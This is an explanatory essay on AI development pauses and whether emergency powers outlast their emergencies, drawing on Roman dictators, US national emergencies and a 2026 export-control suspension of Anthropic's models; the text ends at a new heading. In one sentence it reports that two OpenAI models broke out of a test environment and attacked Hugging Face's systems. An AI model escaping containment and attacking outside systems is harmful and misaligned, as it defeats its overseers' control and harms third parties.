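# Can a temporary AI pause stay temporary? Emergency powers, moratoria and how they end

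## What a temporary AI pause would be, and why some expect it to last

An AI pause is a temporary stop to the development of artificial intelligence systems above some level of capability or computing power. The idea became widely known in 2023, when more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists called on AI laboratories to stop for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories would not. The signers included Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The laboratories did not stop, but by late 2026 the proposal had returned in bills before the US Congress and in statements by the laboratories' leaders.

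Supporters of a pause want time for research into keeping AI systems under control. Critics have many objections, one of which is that the pause would not stay temporary. They argue that a global halt would need an authority strong enough to compel every country, and that the people running it would never give up that power.

A moratorium is an agreed or ordered stop to an activity, which its makers present as temporary. An AI pause is one kind of moratorium. An emergency power is authority that a government holds only because of an exceptional threat, such as the authority to close shops during an epidemic. A country can have either without the other, because restricting an activity doesn't require expanding the government's authority, and a government can gain authority without stopping any activity. A legislature could order an AI pause by ordinary statute, or laboratories could agree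 on one, though competition law might make that difficult. The history of emergency powers is therefore relevant to an AI pause only to the extent that the pause would rely on such powers.

How much a pause would stop depends on which systems it covers. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. A regulator can estimate this computing power, or "compute", before training starts, but the model's capabilities are harder to know in advance. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause work on systems whose training takes 10^25 operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Work below such a threshold could continue, and companies could keep selling existing models if the pause applied only to development.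 The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) complains that a laboratory with billions of dollars coming in would keep its revenue while its competitors stood still.

Training is also only part of development. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first large stage of building it, by at least six weeks, while the rest of its research continued. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks this figure is slightly too low. A pause that left research alone might therefore gain very little time. Its effect would also shrink, because better methods get the same capability out of less compute, so a standing body would have to keep lowering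 the limit on compute.

### The permanence argument

The worry about permanence makes a short argument.

1. A global pause needs a world authority: a body able to compel states, including great powers, and not merely to inspect them and report.
2. Authorities created in emergencies do not dissolve.
3. So a global pause brings a permanent world authority.
4. A permanent world authority is worse than the risk the pause averts.

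Matthew Barnett argued along these lines in 2023, as did Nora Belrose in *AI pause will likely backfire*. The conclusion depends on all four steps, and any one of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

Step 1 is a claim about enforcement, and arms control is the obvious challenge to it. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons by treaty with no body above them. Sanders made this comparison in an interview with Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, when he pointed to Ronald Reagan's negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev and said "I think we can do that again now." Under such a treaty, each government checks the other and can resume work if it catches the other cheating, so the prospect of losing the deal keeps both in compliance without a higher authority to compel them. Whether this would work for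 AI depends on verification (the means by which parties check that the others keep an agreement) and on how far a cheater could get before anyone noticed.

Step 2 is a historical generalisation, and it might be false. It might also hold for national governments but not for an international body, since the familiar examples are governments that took more power over their own citizens. An international body depends on member states that can stop paying for it or leave, options that citizens under emergency rule don't have.

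Step 3 presents a tendency as a certainty. If such authorities outlive their emergencies half the time, a global pause with a world authority has an even chance of leaving a permanent authority behind, which is alarming but not certain. The surviving authority may also be much weaker than the one the emergency created. It might be an office with a budget and a director but no power to compel anybody.

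Step 4 is a comparison, and a little algebra shows what it asks of anyone who accepts it. Let *p* be the chance that a pause ends in a permanent world authority and *H* the harm such an authority would do. Let *r* be the amount by which the pause lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe and *C* the harm of that catastrophe. Leaving aside the benefits of AI that any delay postpones, the pause does more harm than good only if

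*p* × *H* > *r* × *C*.

If, for illustration, *p* is 30 percent and *r* is 10 percentage points, the permanent authority has to be more than a third as bad as the catastrophe. A critic who expects a tyranny with no way out could readily accept that, but someone who expects a clumsy regulator, and who means by "catastrophe" the death of everyone, could not. Step 4 depends mostly on *H*, the quantity for which there is the least historical evidence, because no world authority in this sense has ever existed.

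### What can outlast an emergency, and how to count it

People who say that an emergency measure "never ended" may mean any of three things. The restriction may stay in force after it was supposed to stop. Or the restriction may end but the institution that enforced it may survive. For example, laboratories could resume training while the agency that policed them keeps its staff and finds other duties. Finally, the emergency may formally end but the legislature may re-enact the emergency powers as ordinary law.

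It matters which of these the critic has in mind, because a surviving inspectorate might be exactly what the founders of a pause wanted. Belrose warned of a rush of progress if laboratories stopped and governments then removed all limits, and one commenter replied that nobody was proposing to remove all limits. Supporters of a pause generally expect rules to follow it. If every surviving rule counts as a broken promise, nearly every pause proposal fails from the outset. But counting only the dates on which emergencies lapsed will miss absorption, which is the easiest of the three to overlook because the emergency is over on paper.

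People are also more likely to count the emergencies that lasted. Emergencies that drag on for decades lead to court cases and books, but one declared for a flood and dropped five weeks later leaves almost no record, and few people outside the flooded district remember it. This can greatly distort estimates of how often emergencies persist. Suppose that 20 of 100 emergencies persisted and 80 ended on time, and that the public remembers 90 percent of those that persisted and 10 percent of those that ended. It would remember 18 that persisted and 8 that ended. Anyone arguing from those cases would conclude that about 69 percent of emergencies persist, when the true figure is 20 percent.

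The remedy is to start from a list compiled without regard to outcomes, such as every emergency that one government declared over a given period. Recent emergencies cannot be counted either way, because they have not had time to persist or end. Some old measures have become so ordinary that nobody calls them emergency measures any more, which leads people to underestimate how often they persist. Even a low rate of persistence would not show that an AI pause is likely to end, if the few measures that persisted were the ones most like a world authority over AI. Unlike a flood, the danger behind a pause might not recede by itself.

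### The politics in December 2026

Much of what AI companies and their staff asked for in 2026 stops short of a pause. In late July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. The signers wanted the option to slow down but did not ask any company to do so yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Part of the background was a security breach at OpenAI, where two models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

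Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the statement and went further in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that laboratories must slow the rate at which they improve their models, but added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two with the models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed laws to slow AI progress, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a markedly stronger model may help to build its successors. It also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

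On 6 December Amodei wrote that neither Anthropic nor the US industry should pause alone, and that he would support a pause only if it were global, verifiable and included China. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he put the chances of China joining at "very low", "but we should try". He thought it more realistic that democracies would slow their own development and hold China back with export and security controls, while China limited its own AI out of concern for the Communist Party's hold on power. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he also doubted a pause agreement could last. Proponents of the permanence argument have nearly the opposite worry, that nobody could end a pause. They and Amodei could both be right about different pauses, since one backed by a world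 authority might be hard to end and one without that backing might collapse. But a critic who raises both objections to the same plan needs to explain how both could apply to it.

The AI Futures Project wants to pause first and negotiate afterwards. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard for an international deal, such as the group's own Plan A. If the talks fail and China seems set on racing, the United States should resume, as slowly as it can without losing. The opening pause therefore has an exit condition, meaning a stated test or date that loosens or ends a restriction. The deal would last much longer. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take "many years of slowdown", compared with the year or two that Amodei hopes to use, and a longer restraint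 gives any institution more time to become entrenched.

The Sanders-Casar bill, introduced on 23 September, combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI more generally. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules, as Stan reports, so it has an exit condition but no end date. After that, companies could develop or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department. The bill therefore builds in two of the three kinds of persistence, because the department is permanent and control over advanced AI becomes part of ordinary law. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the psychologist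 and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) wrote that he could accept a temporary pause, perhaps even one of several years, but opposed a permanent ban that the United States adopted alone.

The restriction might persist too, for two reasons. The first is how the bill defines what it bans. It would also outlaw any system with a "precursor" trait, and the first such trait it lists is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors themselves attribute this ability to today's models. If they are right, those models would remain banned after the pause ended. The second reason is delay. A president who disliked AI could leave the department half staffed, or officials could argue over the rules for years, and the pause would continue without anyone in Congress voting for it.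 A sunset clause would reverse that default by making the law expire on a set date unless Congress renewed it. The bill was unlikely to pass when its sponsors introduced it, and Casar has since spoken of a narrower one against AI that builds better AI. An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), works in much the same way as the pause. It would stop construction until Congress enacts a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI, however long that takes.

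## The Roman dictatorship and later rules for ending emergency rule

The Roman dictatorship is a famous counterexample to the claim that emergency authorities do not dissolve. When the Republic faced a problem that its ordinary officials could not handle, it could give command to one man, called a dictator, a word that did not yet mean a tyrant. For about three centuries, no dictator used this power to seize the state. Political writers since Machiavelli have treated the office as a model, and several modern rules for ending emergency powers follow from what they believed about it.

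### How a dictatorship worked

Rome normally divided power among many elected officials. The highest were two consuls, who served for one year and could veto each other. This made tyranny difficult, but it could also leave the city deadlocked while an enemy approached. Rome had no written constitution, so historians have to infer the rules of the dictatorship from what the Romans did, as Devereaux (2022) does in *Collections*.

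Usually the Senate, a council of former officials, declared the need for a dictator by advising the consuls to appoint one. The consuls did not have to follow this advice, but they almost always did. One consul then named the dictator and could choose anyone except himself. If the consuls disagreed, they drew lots for the right to choose. In 249 BC the Senate told Publius Claudius Pulcher to appoint a dictator because he had bungled his command, and he was so angry that he named one of his former slaves. The appointment was valid, but the outcry forced his appointee to step down. A popular assembly may also have had to confirm each dictator's authority, though no record survives of it refusing.

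A consul named a dictator for one task, usually fighting a war, but sometimes one as small as holding elections while the consuls were away or hammering a nail into a temple wall to ward off plague. The dictator's power was limited to that task. In 363 BC Lucius Manlius Capitolinus was appointed to hammer the nail, but he began raising an army for a war he wanted to fight. He had to resign before he reached the battlefield, and faced prosecution the next year. In 494 BC Manius Valerius won the war he had been appointed to fight, then urged the Senate to compromise with the common people, who were in revolt. When it refused, he told the senators that he could not settle the quarrel with a dictator's powers, and resigned.

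Within his task a dictator outranked every other official, but the others kept their posts. In Devereaux's account, he had no power over the tribunes, whose job was to protect the common people and who could obstruct almost anything, and he needed an assembly to pass the laws he proposed. Even so, according to van den Berge in *Roman Dictatorship*, the political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar found seven dictators who got laws passed that significantly changed the structure of government.

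On the usual account, a dictator served until he had finished the task or for six months, whichever came first. Many left much earlier. Cincinnatus, the most famous dictator, resigned after 15 days in 458 BC, and he or a relative resigned after 21 days in 439. Devereaux attributes these early resignations partly to ambition, since the term was so short that a dictator gained more politically from a quick success and a showy resignation than from staying a few more months.

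### How many overstayed

Wilson, in *Timeline of the Roman Dictatorship*, counts at least 85 dictatorships over three centuries, and van den Berge counts 88 between 501 and 202 BC. None of these dictators took over the state or led a major revolt.

It is harder to say how many overstayed, because the six-month limit may not have been a firm rule. In Cassius Dio's *Roman History* (36.34.1), a speaker says the Romans never appointed a dictator for longer than six months, but Dio was writing about four centuries after the old dictatorship had lapsed. According to van den Berge, *The Dictator's Trust* (2012), by the legal historian Marc de Wilde, found that six of the 94 recorded dictators seem to have stayed well past six months, and no surviving source describes a controversy about it. That is about 6 percent, and the share is lower for the early dictators if the six include Sulla or Caesar,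 who revived the office in the first century BC. The official Roman lists also contain four years in which a dictator supposedly governed without consuls, which would be clear cases of overstaying, but the historian Timothy Cornell calls these years "a blatant antiquarian fabrication" (quoted in Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic*).

Wilson thinks a dictatorship had no set time limit, lasted as long as it was needed, and ended through custom and trust, according to a review of his book, *Mark B. Wilson, Dictator. The Evolution of the Roman Dictatorship* (Díaz Fernández, 2023). De Wilde similarly argues that moral and religious norms, above all the duty to keep faith with the public, mattered as much as formal rules. Devereaux puts more weight on the dictator's lack of soldiers who would help him keep power. His soldiers were citizens who would have had to help abolish their own voting assemblies,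 and he did not command them long enough to win their personal loyalty.

These explanations can all be true, but they have different implications for an AI pause. The founders of a new authority could copy the six-month term and deny the authority an army, but they could not copy three centuries of custom, because its officials would have no predecessors whose example they would be ashamed to depart from.

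The Roman record makes emergency powers in general look better than they are. Many dictators were appointed for tasks with a clear end, such as holding an election. Much of the evidence also comes from Livy, who wrote long after the events and wanted to give his readers examples of good and bad character. Few of these cases resemble a pause that is meant to last for years and has no obvious moment at which the danger is over.

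### Sulla and Caesar

After 202 BC the Romans appointed no dictator for about 120 years. Their wars had moved overseas, where governors called proconsuls held commands for years at a time. A proconsul had nearly a dictator's freedom within his province, as van den Berge notes, but no custom obliged him to resign as soon as the crisis was over. This resembles absorption into ordinary law, because the emergency office disappeared while much of its power became a normal part of government. That power was more dangerous in the hands of proconsuls, because long commands produced armies loyal to their generals.

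Sulla captured Rome in 82 BC with an army he had led for more than five years. One consul was dead and the other had fled, so the Senate chose a caretaker whose only job was to hold new elections. While Sulla's soldiers were killing thousands of his opponents, he made the caretaker propose a law instead. The law appointed Sulla dictator for "reforming the constitution", a task no dictator had ever had, and set no time limit. It also let him legislate alone and exempted him from the tribunes' powers. He rewrote much of the constitution and had resigned by the start of 79 BC.

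Caesar removed the time limit in stages. In 49 BC, after he too had marched on Italy with a loyal army, a law made him dictator, and he held the office for eleven days to run elections. His next term lasted about a year, and in 46 BC he was appointed for ten years. Early in 44 BC he became dictator for life, and a group of senators killed him within two months. Mark Antony, his former deputy, then passed a law that made it a capital crime to propose or accept a dictatorship.

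Devereaux concludes that the old institution did not fail, and that Sulla created a new office with an old name. Machiavelli reached a similar verdict in his *Discourses on Livy*, in the chapter that a 1996 translation calls *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*. He blamed authority that citizens take for themselves and defended authority granted by free vote. Wilson, by contrast, thinks Sulla stayed fairly close to the traditional pattern and that Caesar broke the Romans' trust. Sulla did have a task and did resign, which supports Wilson's view. But Devereaux has the better case on procedure, because the Senate had not asked for a dictator and no consul had named Sulla.

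The name still did some harm, because Sulla probably wanted a title that sounded traditional and might make his reforms look legitimate, and Caesar then had a recent example to copy. The makers of a temporary authority might therefore do better to abolish it when its work is done than to leave it dormant, since somebody else could later exploit its good reputation.

### Rules for ending emergency powers

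Modern constitutions write down much of what the Romans left to custom. Nine out of ten now have emergency provisions, according to *State of Emergency*, an economic study of them, and at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019.

The Romans kept the declaration of an emergency separate from the use of emergency powers. In a modern equivalent, parliament declares the emergency and the government acts. Article 16 of the French constitution instead lets the president decide both whether an emergency exists and how long it lasts. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) notes that Charles de Gaulle used Article 16 in 1961 against an attempted military revolt in Algeria, and kept the powers for months after the revolt had collapsed. An AI pause could follow the Roman practice if the agency running the pause had no say in whether it was still needed. This separation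 helps much less when one party controls both bodies.

A fixed term also limits emergency power. In Livy's history, *Ab urbe condita*, a magistrate asks the Romans to cut the censors' term from five years to 18 months, arguing that where an office's powers cannot be limited, its term should be. The argument suits emergencies particularly well because nobody can list in advance every power an unknown crisis will require.

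A sunset clause applies the same idea to a law by making it expire unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then need a majority to keep the law, whereas otherwise opponents would need a majority to repeal it. If the legislature is deadlocked, the law expires instead of staying in force.

Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, describes several versions of the sunset clause. In the simplest, the law expires on a set date. He thinks this often suits emergencies, and that legislators may be more willing to grant sweeping powers that have an end date. Other versions let the legislature extend the law after a review. Drafters must then choose the length of the trial period, the criteria for the review, the majority needed for an extension, and whether the extended law expires again or becomes permanent. If one vote can make the law permanent, the clause gives protection only once.

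Frazier also explains how sunset clauses fail. Sponsors win over doubters by promising an honest review, but then the political mood changes or the review leaves out something important, and the temporary law becomes permanent. Repeated extensions can have much the same effect, as in France after 2015. US presidents can renew a national emergency every year on their own.

He also recommends "sunrise clauses", which delay a law until the regulator has shown that it can enforce it. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill is almost the reverse. It would last until a new department was ready, so slow hiring would prolong the pause rather than delay its start.

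### Ackerman's escalator

A government that wants to keep its emergency powers usually has the majority to win an ordinary renewal vote. Ackerman's remedy is the "supermajoritarian escalator", in which each renewal needs a larger majority than the one before. He designed it after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when he expected terrorism to recur at unpredictable intervals. Wars usually end, but he thought the war on terror would not, so a government could always point to the next attack. His main fear was a state that became too strong in the long run. He also wanted the legislature to keep reviewing and reauthorising emergency measures, not just approve them after the fact, as Abraham Lincoln had asked Congress to do in the Civil War.

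Suppose a legislature has 300 members, of whom 170 support the government and 130 oppose it, and it counts absent members as voting against renewal. The majorities in the table are illustrative.

| Renewal | Majority needed | Votes needed | Votes the government needs from the opposition | Votes that can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | More than half | 151 | 0 | 150 |
| Second | Three-fifths | 180 | 10 | 121 |
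| Third | Two-thirds | 200 | 30 | 101 |
| Fourth and later | Three-quarters | 225 | 55 | 76 |

The government can pass the first renewal with its own votes. A united opposition can end the emergency at the second renewal, and 76 members are enough to end it at the fourth. A government that expects a long crisis therefore has to keep part of the opposition convinced from the start, which gives it a reason to share information and avoid abuses.

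The drawback is that a minority can end emergency rule while the emergency is still real, or trade its votes for unrelated favours. A ruling party with 225 seats would pass every step without votes from other parties. The drafters would also have to stop a government from letting the emergency lapse and declaring a new one the next day, which would return it to the first step.

South Africa's constitution limits how long an emergency can last with a version of the escalator, requiring a larger majority for later extensions than for the first. Ackerman points out that it also protects an unusually broad range of rights during an emergency, including equality, human dignity and life, with detailed safeguards for people detained without trial. These protections limit what the government can do while the emergency lasts, which matters because even a government that respects every deadline could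 do great damage before the first one.

Ackerman built his scheme for threats that a state will survive. He recognised that a threat to the state's existence calls for more caution about limiting emergency powers, because a limit might rule out the one measure that would save the state. An AI pause doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its supporters fear a catastrophe that no government would survive, but the pause would come beforehand, while legislatures could still meet and vote every few months. However, a mistaken vote to end the pause could do far more harm than a mistake in the cases Ackerman had in mind.

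### Can a ruler ignore the deadline?

The main objection to all these rules is that a ruler strong enough to deal with the emergency is also strong enough to ignore them. Van den Berge makes a historical version of this objection, criticising Ackerman for believing that rigid formal limits controlled the Roman dictators, when informal ones probably mattered more. If he is right, Rome's success is poor evidence that written deadlines are enough by themselves.

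Modern evidence supports the objection to some extent. *State of Emergency* identifies emergencies that broke constitutional rules, some by running past the maximum term. It also finds that countries take longer to return to normal when an emergency adds substantially more to the executive's power, which is worrying for any plan that needs a very powerful authority. Rulers can also change the rules while they hold emergency powers. After a failed coup in 2016, President Erdogan of Turkey declared an emergency, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and changed the constitution to give the president more power.

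One reply is that a clear deadline makes overstaying visible. A ruler depends on soldiers, judges and officials, and any of them who disobeys alone takes a serious risk. With a fixed date, they all learn at the same moment that the ruler's authority has run out, and each knows that the others know it. A limit such as "until the danger has passed" creates no such moment, because the ruler can always say that it hasn't. Devereaux makes the related point that Rome's other magistrates would surely have stopped cooperating with a dictator who announced that he was staying on.

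The reply holds where people are able and willing to refuse. Sulla's soldiers were not, since they had followed him for years and could expect punishment if he lost. A deadline also does little to stop a ruler who can get a new term before the old one ends, as Caesar did repeatedly. The title of dictator for life finally made his intentions plain and spurred on the men who killed him, but his death did not restore the Republic.

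A world authority over AI could resemble either the early dictators or Sulla, depending on what it controlled. If it relied on its member states, they could withdraw their support on the day its mandate expired. If it had its own forces, strong enough to compel a great power, the expiry date in its charter would constrain it much less.

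## National emergencies in the United States and the 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency expires after one year unless the president renews it by sending Congress a notice. The oldest one still in force dates from 1979. Congress can end an emergency early, but since 1983 that has required either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

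### What Congress found in 1973

In 1972 two senators, Frank Church and Charles Mathias, wanted to end an emergency that President Truman had declared in December 1950 because of the Korean War. The fighting in Korea had stopped in 1953, but the government was now using the declaration to fight in Vietnam. A special Senate committee looked into it and found that four national emergencies were in effect. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) lists the other three. Franklin Roosevelt declared one in 1933 to close the banks. Richard Nixon declared one in 1970 so that reservists could move the mail during a postal strike, and another in 1971 to deal with the balance of payments.

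The committee counted 470 provisions of federal law that gave the president extra authority in an emergency. Most of them could be used only after a president declared an emergency, but any declaration activated them all, so one issued over a postal strike had made available powers that Congress had written for wars. No law made declarations expire. An emergency continued until somebody ended it, and presidents had little reason to give up the extra powers.

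The Act that followed passed the House by 388 votes to 5, and Gerald Ford signed it in September 1976. It made the powers activated by the four old declarations dormant again after two years. For new emergencies, the president has to make a formal declaration and name the powers it activates. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* lists three main safeguards in the original law. An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it, a provision the House added during debate. Congress could end an emergency at any time by concurrent resolution, a vote of both houses that the president cannot veto. Congress would also consider every six months whether each emergency should continue.

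The six-monthly review has had little effect. The law's text suggests that Congress would vote on each emergency every six months, but the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2023) explains that both houses have read it as allowing a vote, not requiring one. Congress therefore acts only if a member introduces a resolution to end an emergency, which then moves on a fast schedule.

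### How Congress lost its veto

The second safeguard disappeared because of an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge allowed him to remain in the United States. The House of Representatives overturned that decision by its own vote, as immigration law allowed. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that this was unconstitutional, because a vote that changes people's legal rights is legislation and must pass both houses and go to the president for signature or veto.

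The ruling also invalidated the concurrent resolution in the National Emergencies Act, and in 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The Niskanen Center describes this and similar changes as a significant shift of power to the executive. Under the original Act, if all members voted, 218 representatives and 51 senators could end an emergency. Ending one over a veto now takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators. Ackerman's escalator would instead require ever larger majorities to continue an emergency.

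In February 2019 Donald Trump declared an emergency at the southern border, partly to pay for a wall that Congress had declined to fund in full. Within a month the House had voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate 59 to 41. Those votes would have ended it under the 1976 text, but after the change in the law Trump could veto the resolution, and he did. The House fell well short of the two-thirds it needed to override him. Joe Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office in 2021, and Trump reinstated it on the first day of his second term.

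Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency by joint resolution in April 2023. The Senate passed it by 68 votes to 23, with many Democrats in favour, and Biden signed it although he had opposed it. He had already planned to end the emergency a month later, so the case shows that Congress can hurry a president who is about to end an emergency, but it is much weaker evidence that Congress can end one the president wants to continue.

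Some members of Congress want emergencies to lapse by default rather than continue. The *Article One Act* (Office of Rep. Roy, 2026), a bill drafted in June, would require Congress to pass a law to renew one.

### How many emergencies last

Counts of the national emergencies in force vary. The Congressional Research Service found 37 in November 2021, and Little (2025) put the number at around 40 in January 2025. The title of The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a more recent figure of 48, but other recent counts are several higher or lower. The records are untidy. For example, they seem to include no renewal or termination of the 2009 swine flu emergency, which presumably expired by default after a year.

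The oldest is the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared in November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, which still blocks Iranian government property. As of June 2026, the latest renewal was in November 2025. Later presidents had new reasons to keep the declaration because the conflict with Iran continued after the hostage crisis.

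A full list of older emergencies is a better guide to how long emergencies last than one famous case. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) records 34 declarations between 1979 and the end of 2001. Of these, 14 ended within five years, ten ended later, and ten (about 29 percent) were still in force in June 2026, more than 24 years after they were declared. These figures somewhat understate how long emergencies last, because in four of the 14 quick endings the president revoked one emergency in the same order that declared another on a closely related subject.

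The emergencies that ended often did so after conditions had visibly changed. George H. W. Bush ended the Panama emergency in 1990, a few months after US troops removed the country's ruler, and the South Africa emergency in 1991, as apartheid was ending. An emergency that suspended wage rules after Hurricane Katrina lasted eight weeks.

Of the ten emergencies declared before 2002 that are still in force, nine deal with foreign governments, foreign trade, terrorism or weapons, and the tenth concerns drug traffickers abroad. Most of them freeze property or forbid transactions. The people they hurt mostly live in other countries and cannot vote in American elections, and ending sanctions can look like a concession to an enemy. Renewing them takes only a notice that few people read. In 2018 the government let one of the Iran emergencies lapse for two months, apparently by oversight, then renewed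 it as though it had never lapsed. An AI pause would hurt large American companies with money for lobbyists and lawyers, so it would probably face far more pressure to end.

### Export controls without a statute

Presidents repeatedly used emergency powers to keep export controls in force, and the government later used export controls against Anthropic. Congress passed the Export Administration Act of 1979 with an expiry date, then repeatedly failed to agree on a replacement in time. Each time the statute lapsed, the president declared an emergency and kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on foreign transactions. The Brennan Center lists six such declarations, the first in 1983. George W. Bush made the last in August 2001, and for the next 17 years American export controls depended on that declaration and its annual renewals.

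The controls continued past the statute's expiry date because a second law let the president keep them in force. Few people in Congress wanted them to stop, but the two houses could not agree on the terms, and the emergency meant they did not have to. Anyone writing a sunset clause for an AI pause would need to check which other powers the executive could use after it expired.

In 2018 Congress finally passed the Export Control Reform Act, which has no expiry date. In a sense, this absorbed the emergency controls into ordinary law, although export controls had been ordinary law to begin with and the emergency only filled a gap. Trump still renewed Bush's emergency in August 2025.

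### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs offered a general theory of such leftovers in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that government expands quickly in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but stays larger than it was before and larger than it would have been without the crisis, so the next crisis starts from a higher level. He called this pattern a ratchet.

Higgs cared more about the government's authority than about its budget. During the First World War the United States ran the railways, controlled food supplies and lent money to industry through a War Finance Corporation. It dismantled most of this soon afterwards. But in 1932 the Hoover administration used the corporation as the model for a new lender, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, and in 1933 Roosevelt closed the banks under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. During the Second World War the government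 introduced rationing and price controls, which it later ended, but it kept the wartime income tax that most workers paid through deductions from their wages.

Higgs's explanation relies heavily on ideology. After a crisis, people are used to what the government did in it, courts have approved the measures, and some officials and businesses depend on them. A crisis alone does not produce a ratchet. Higgs's own counterexample is the depression of the 1890s, when Grover Cleveland's administration refused most demands for intervention and the federal government hardly grew.

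One criticism is that the budget figures fit Higgs's theory unevenly. Federal spending was about 10 percent of national income in 1940, above 40 percent in 1944 and about 11 percent in 1948. It soon rose again, mostly because of the Cold War. In 1993 the economist Randall Holcombe looked for ratchets in federal spending and doubted that they explained much of its growth. Sweden is also a problem for the theory, since it stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the democratic world. Pensions, health care and rising incomes pushed up spending almost everywhere, so some of the growth Higgs attributed to crises would probably have happened without them.

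These objections are weaker against his claim about authority, because budget tables don't show that a president in 1933 could close the banks under a law from 1917. But authority is hard to count, and a historian who looks for surviving powers will find some after any crisis. Some survive because voters like them. Deposit insurance, for instance, began in the banking crisis of 1933, and few people now want to abolish it.

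Even if Higgs is right, his theory only partly supports the permanence argument against an AI pause. That argument depends on emergency authorities surviving with their main powers intact. In Higgs's account, most of the emergency apparatus disappears, and the danger comes later, when somebody finds a new use for what remains.

### The order against Anthropic

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models were three days old and shared the same underlying system. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was on general sale. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

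Lutnick wrote that, "until further notice", Anthropic needed a licence before it could give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it suspended both models for everybody, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Its older models stayed available.

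The suspension restricted access to finished models but left Anthropic free to develop new ones, so it was not an AI pause. It is still useful evidence because the US government had never before stopped a company from offering its leading AI models, and the order had no end date.

Lutnick did not rely on a national emergency. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in his letter. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), an expert said the Commerce Department had never used this power. The second ground was a regulation that lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of a product reaching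 the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public rulemaking (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The department had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) said the method was not new but called the breadth of the order unprecedented.

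Because the power came from ordinary law, even the weak limits of the National Emergencies Act did not apply. This made the restriction easier to impose, since Lutnick did not have to publicly declare an emergency. It also left fewer ways for the restriction to end, since he did not have to renew it after a year and opponents in Congress had no fast route to a vote on it.

His authority was also doubtful. Customers use these models over the internet, and the models stay on Anthropic's computers. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The first ground was therefore weak, and the second named particular countries, while the order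 covered all foreigners. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### Who could lift it, and why he did

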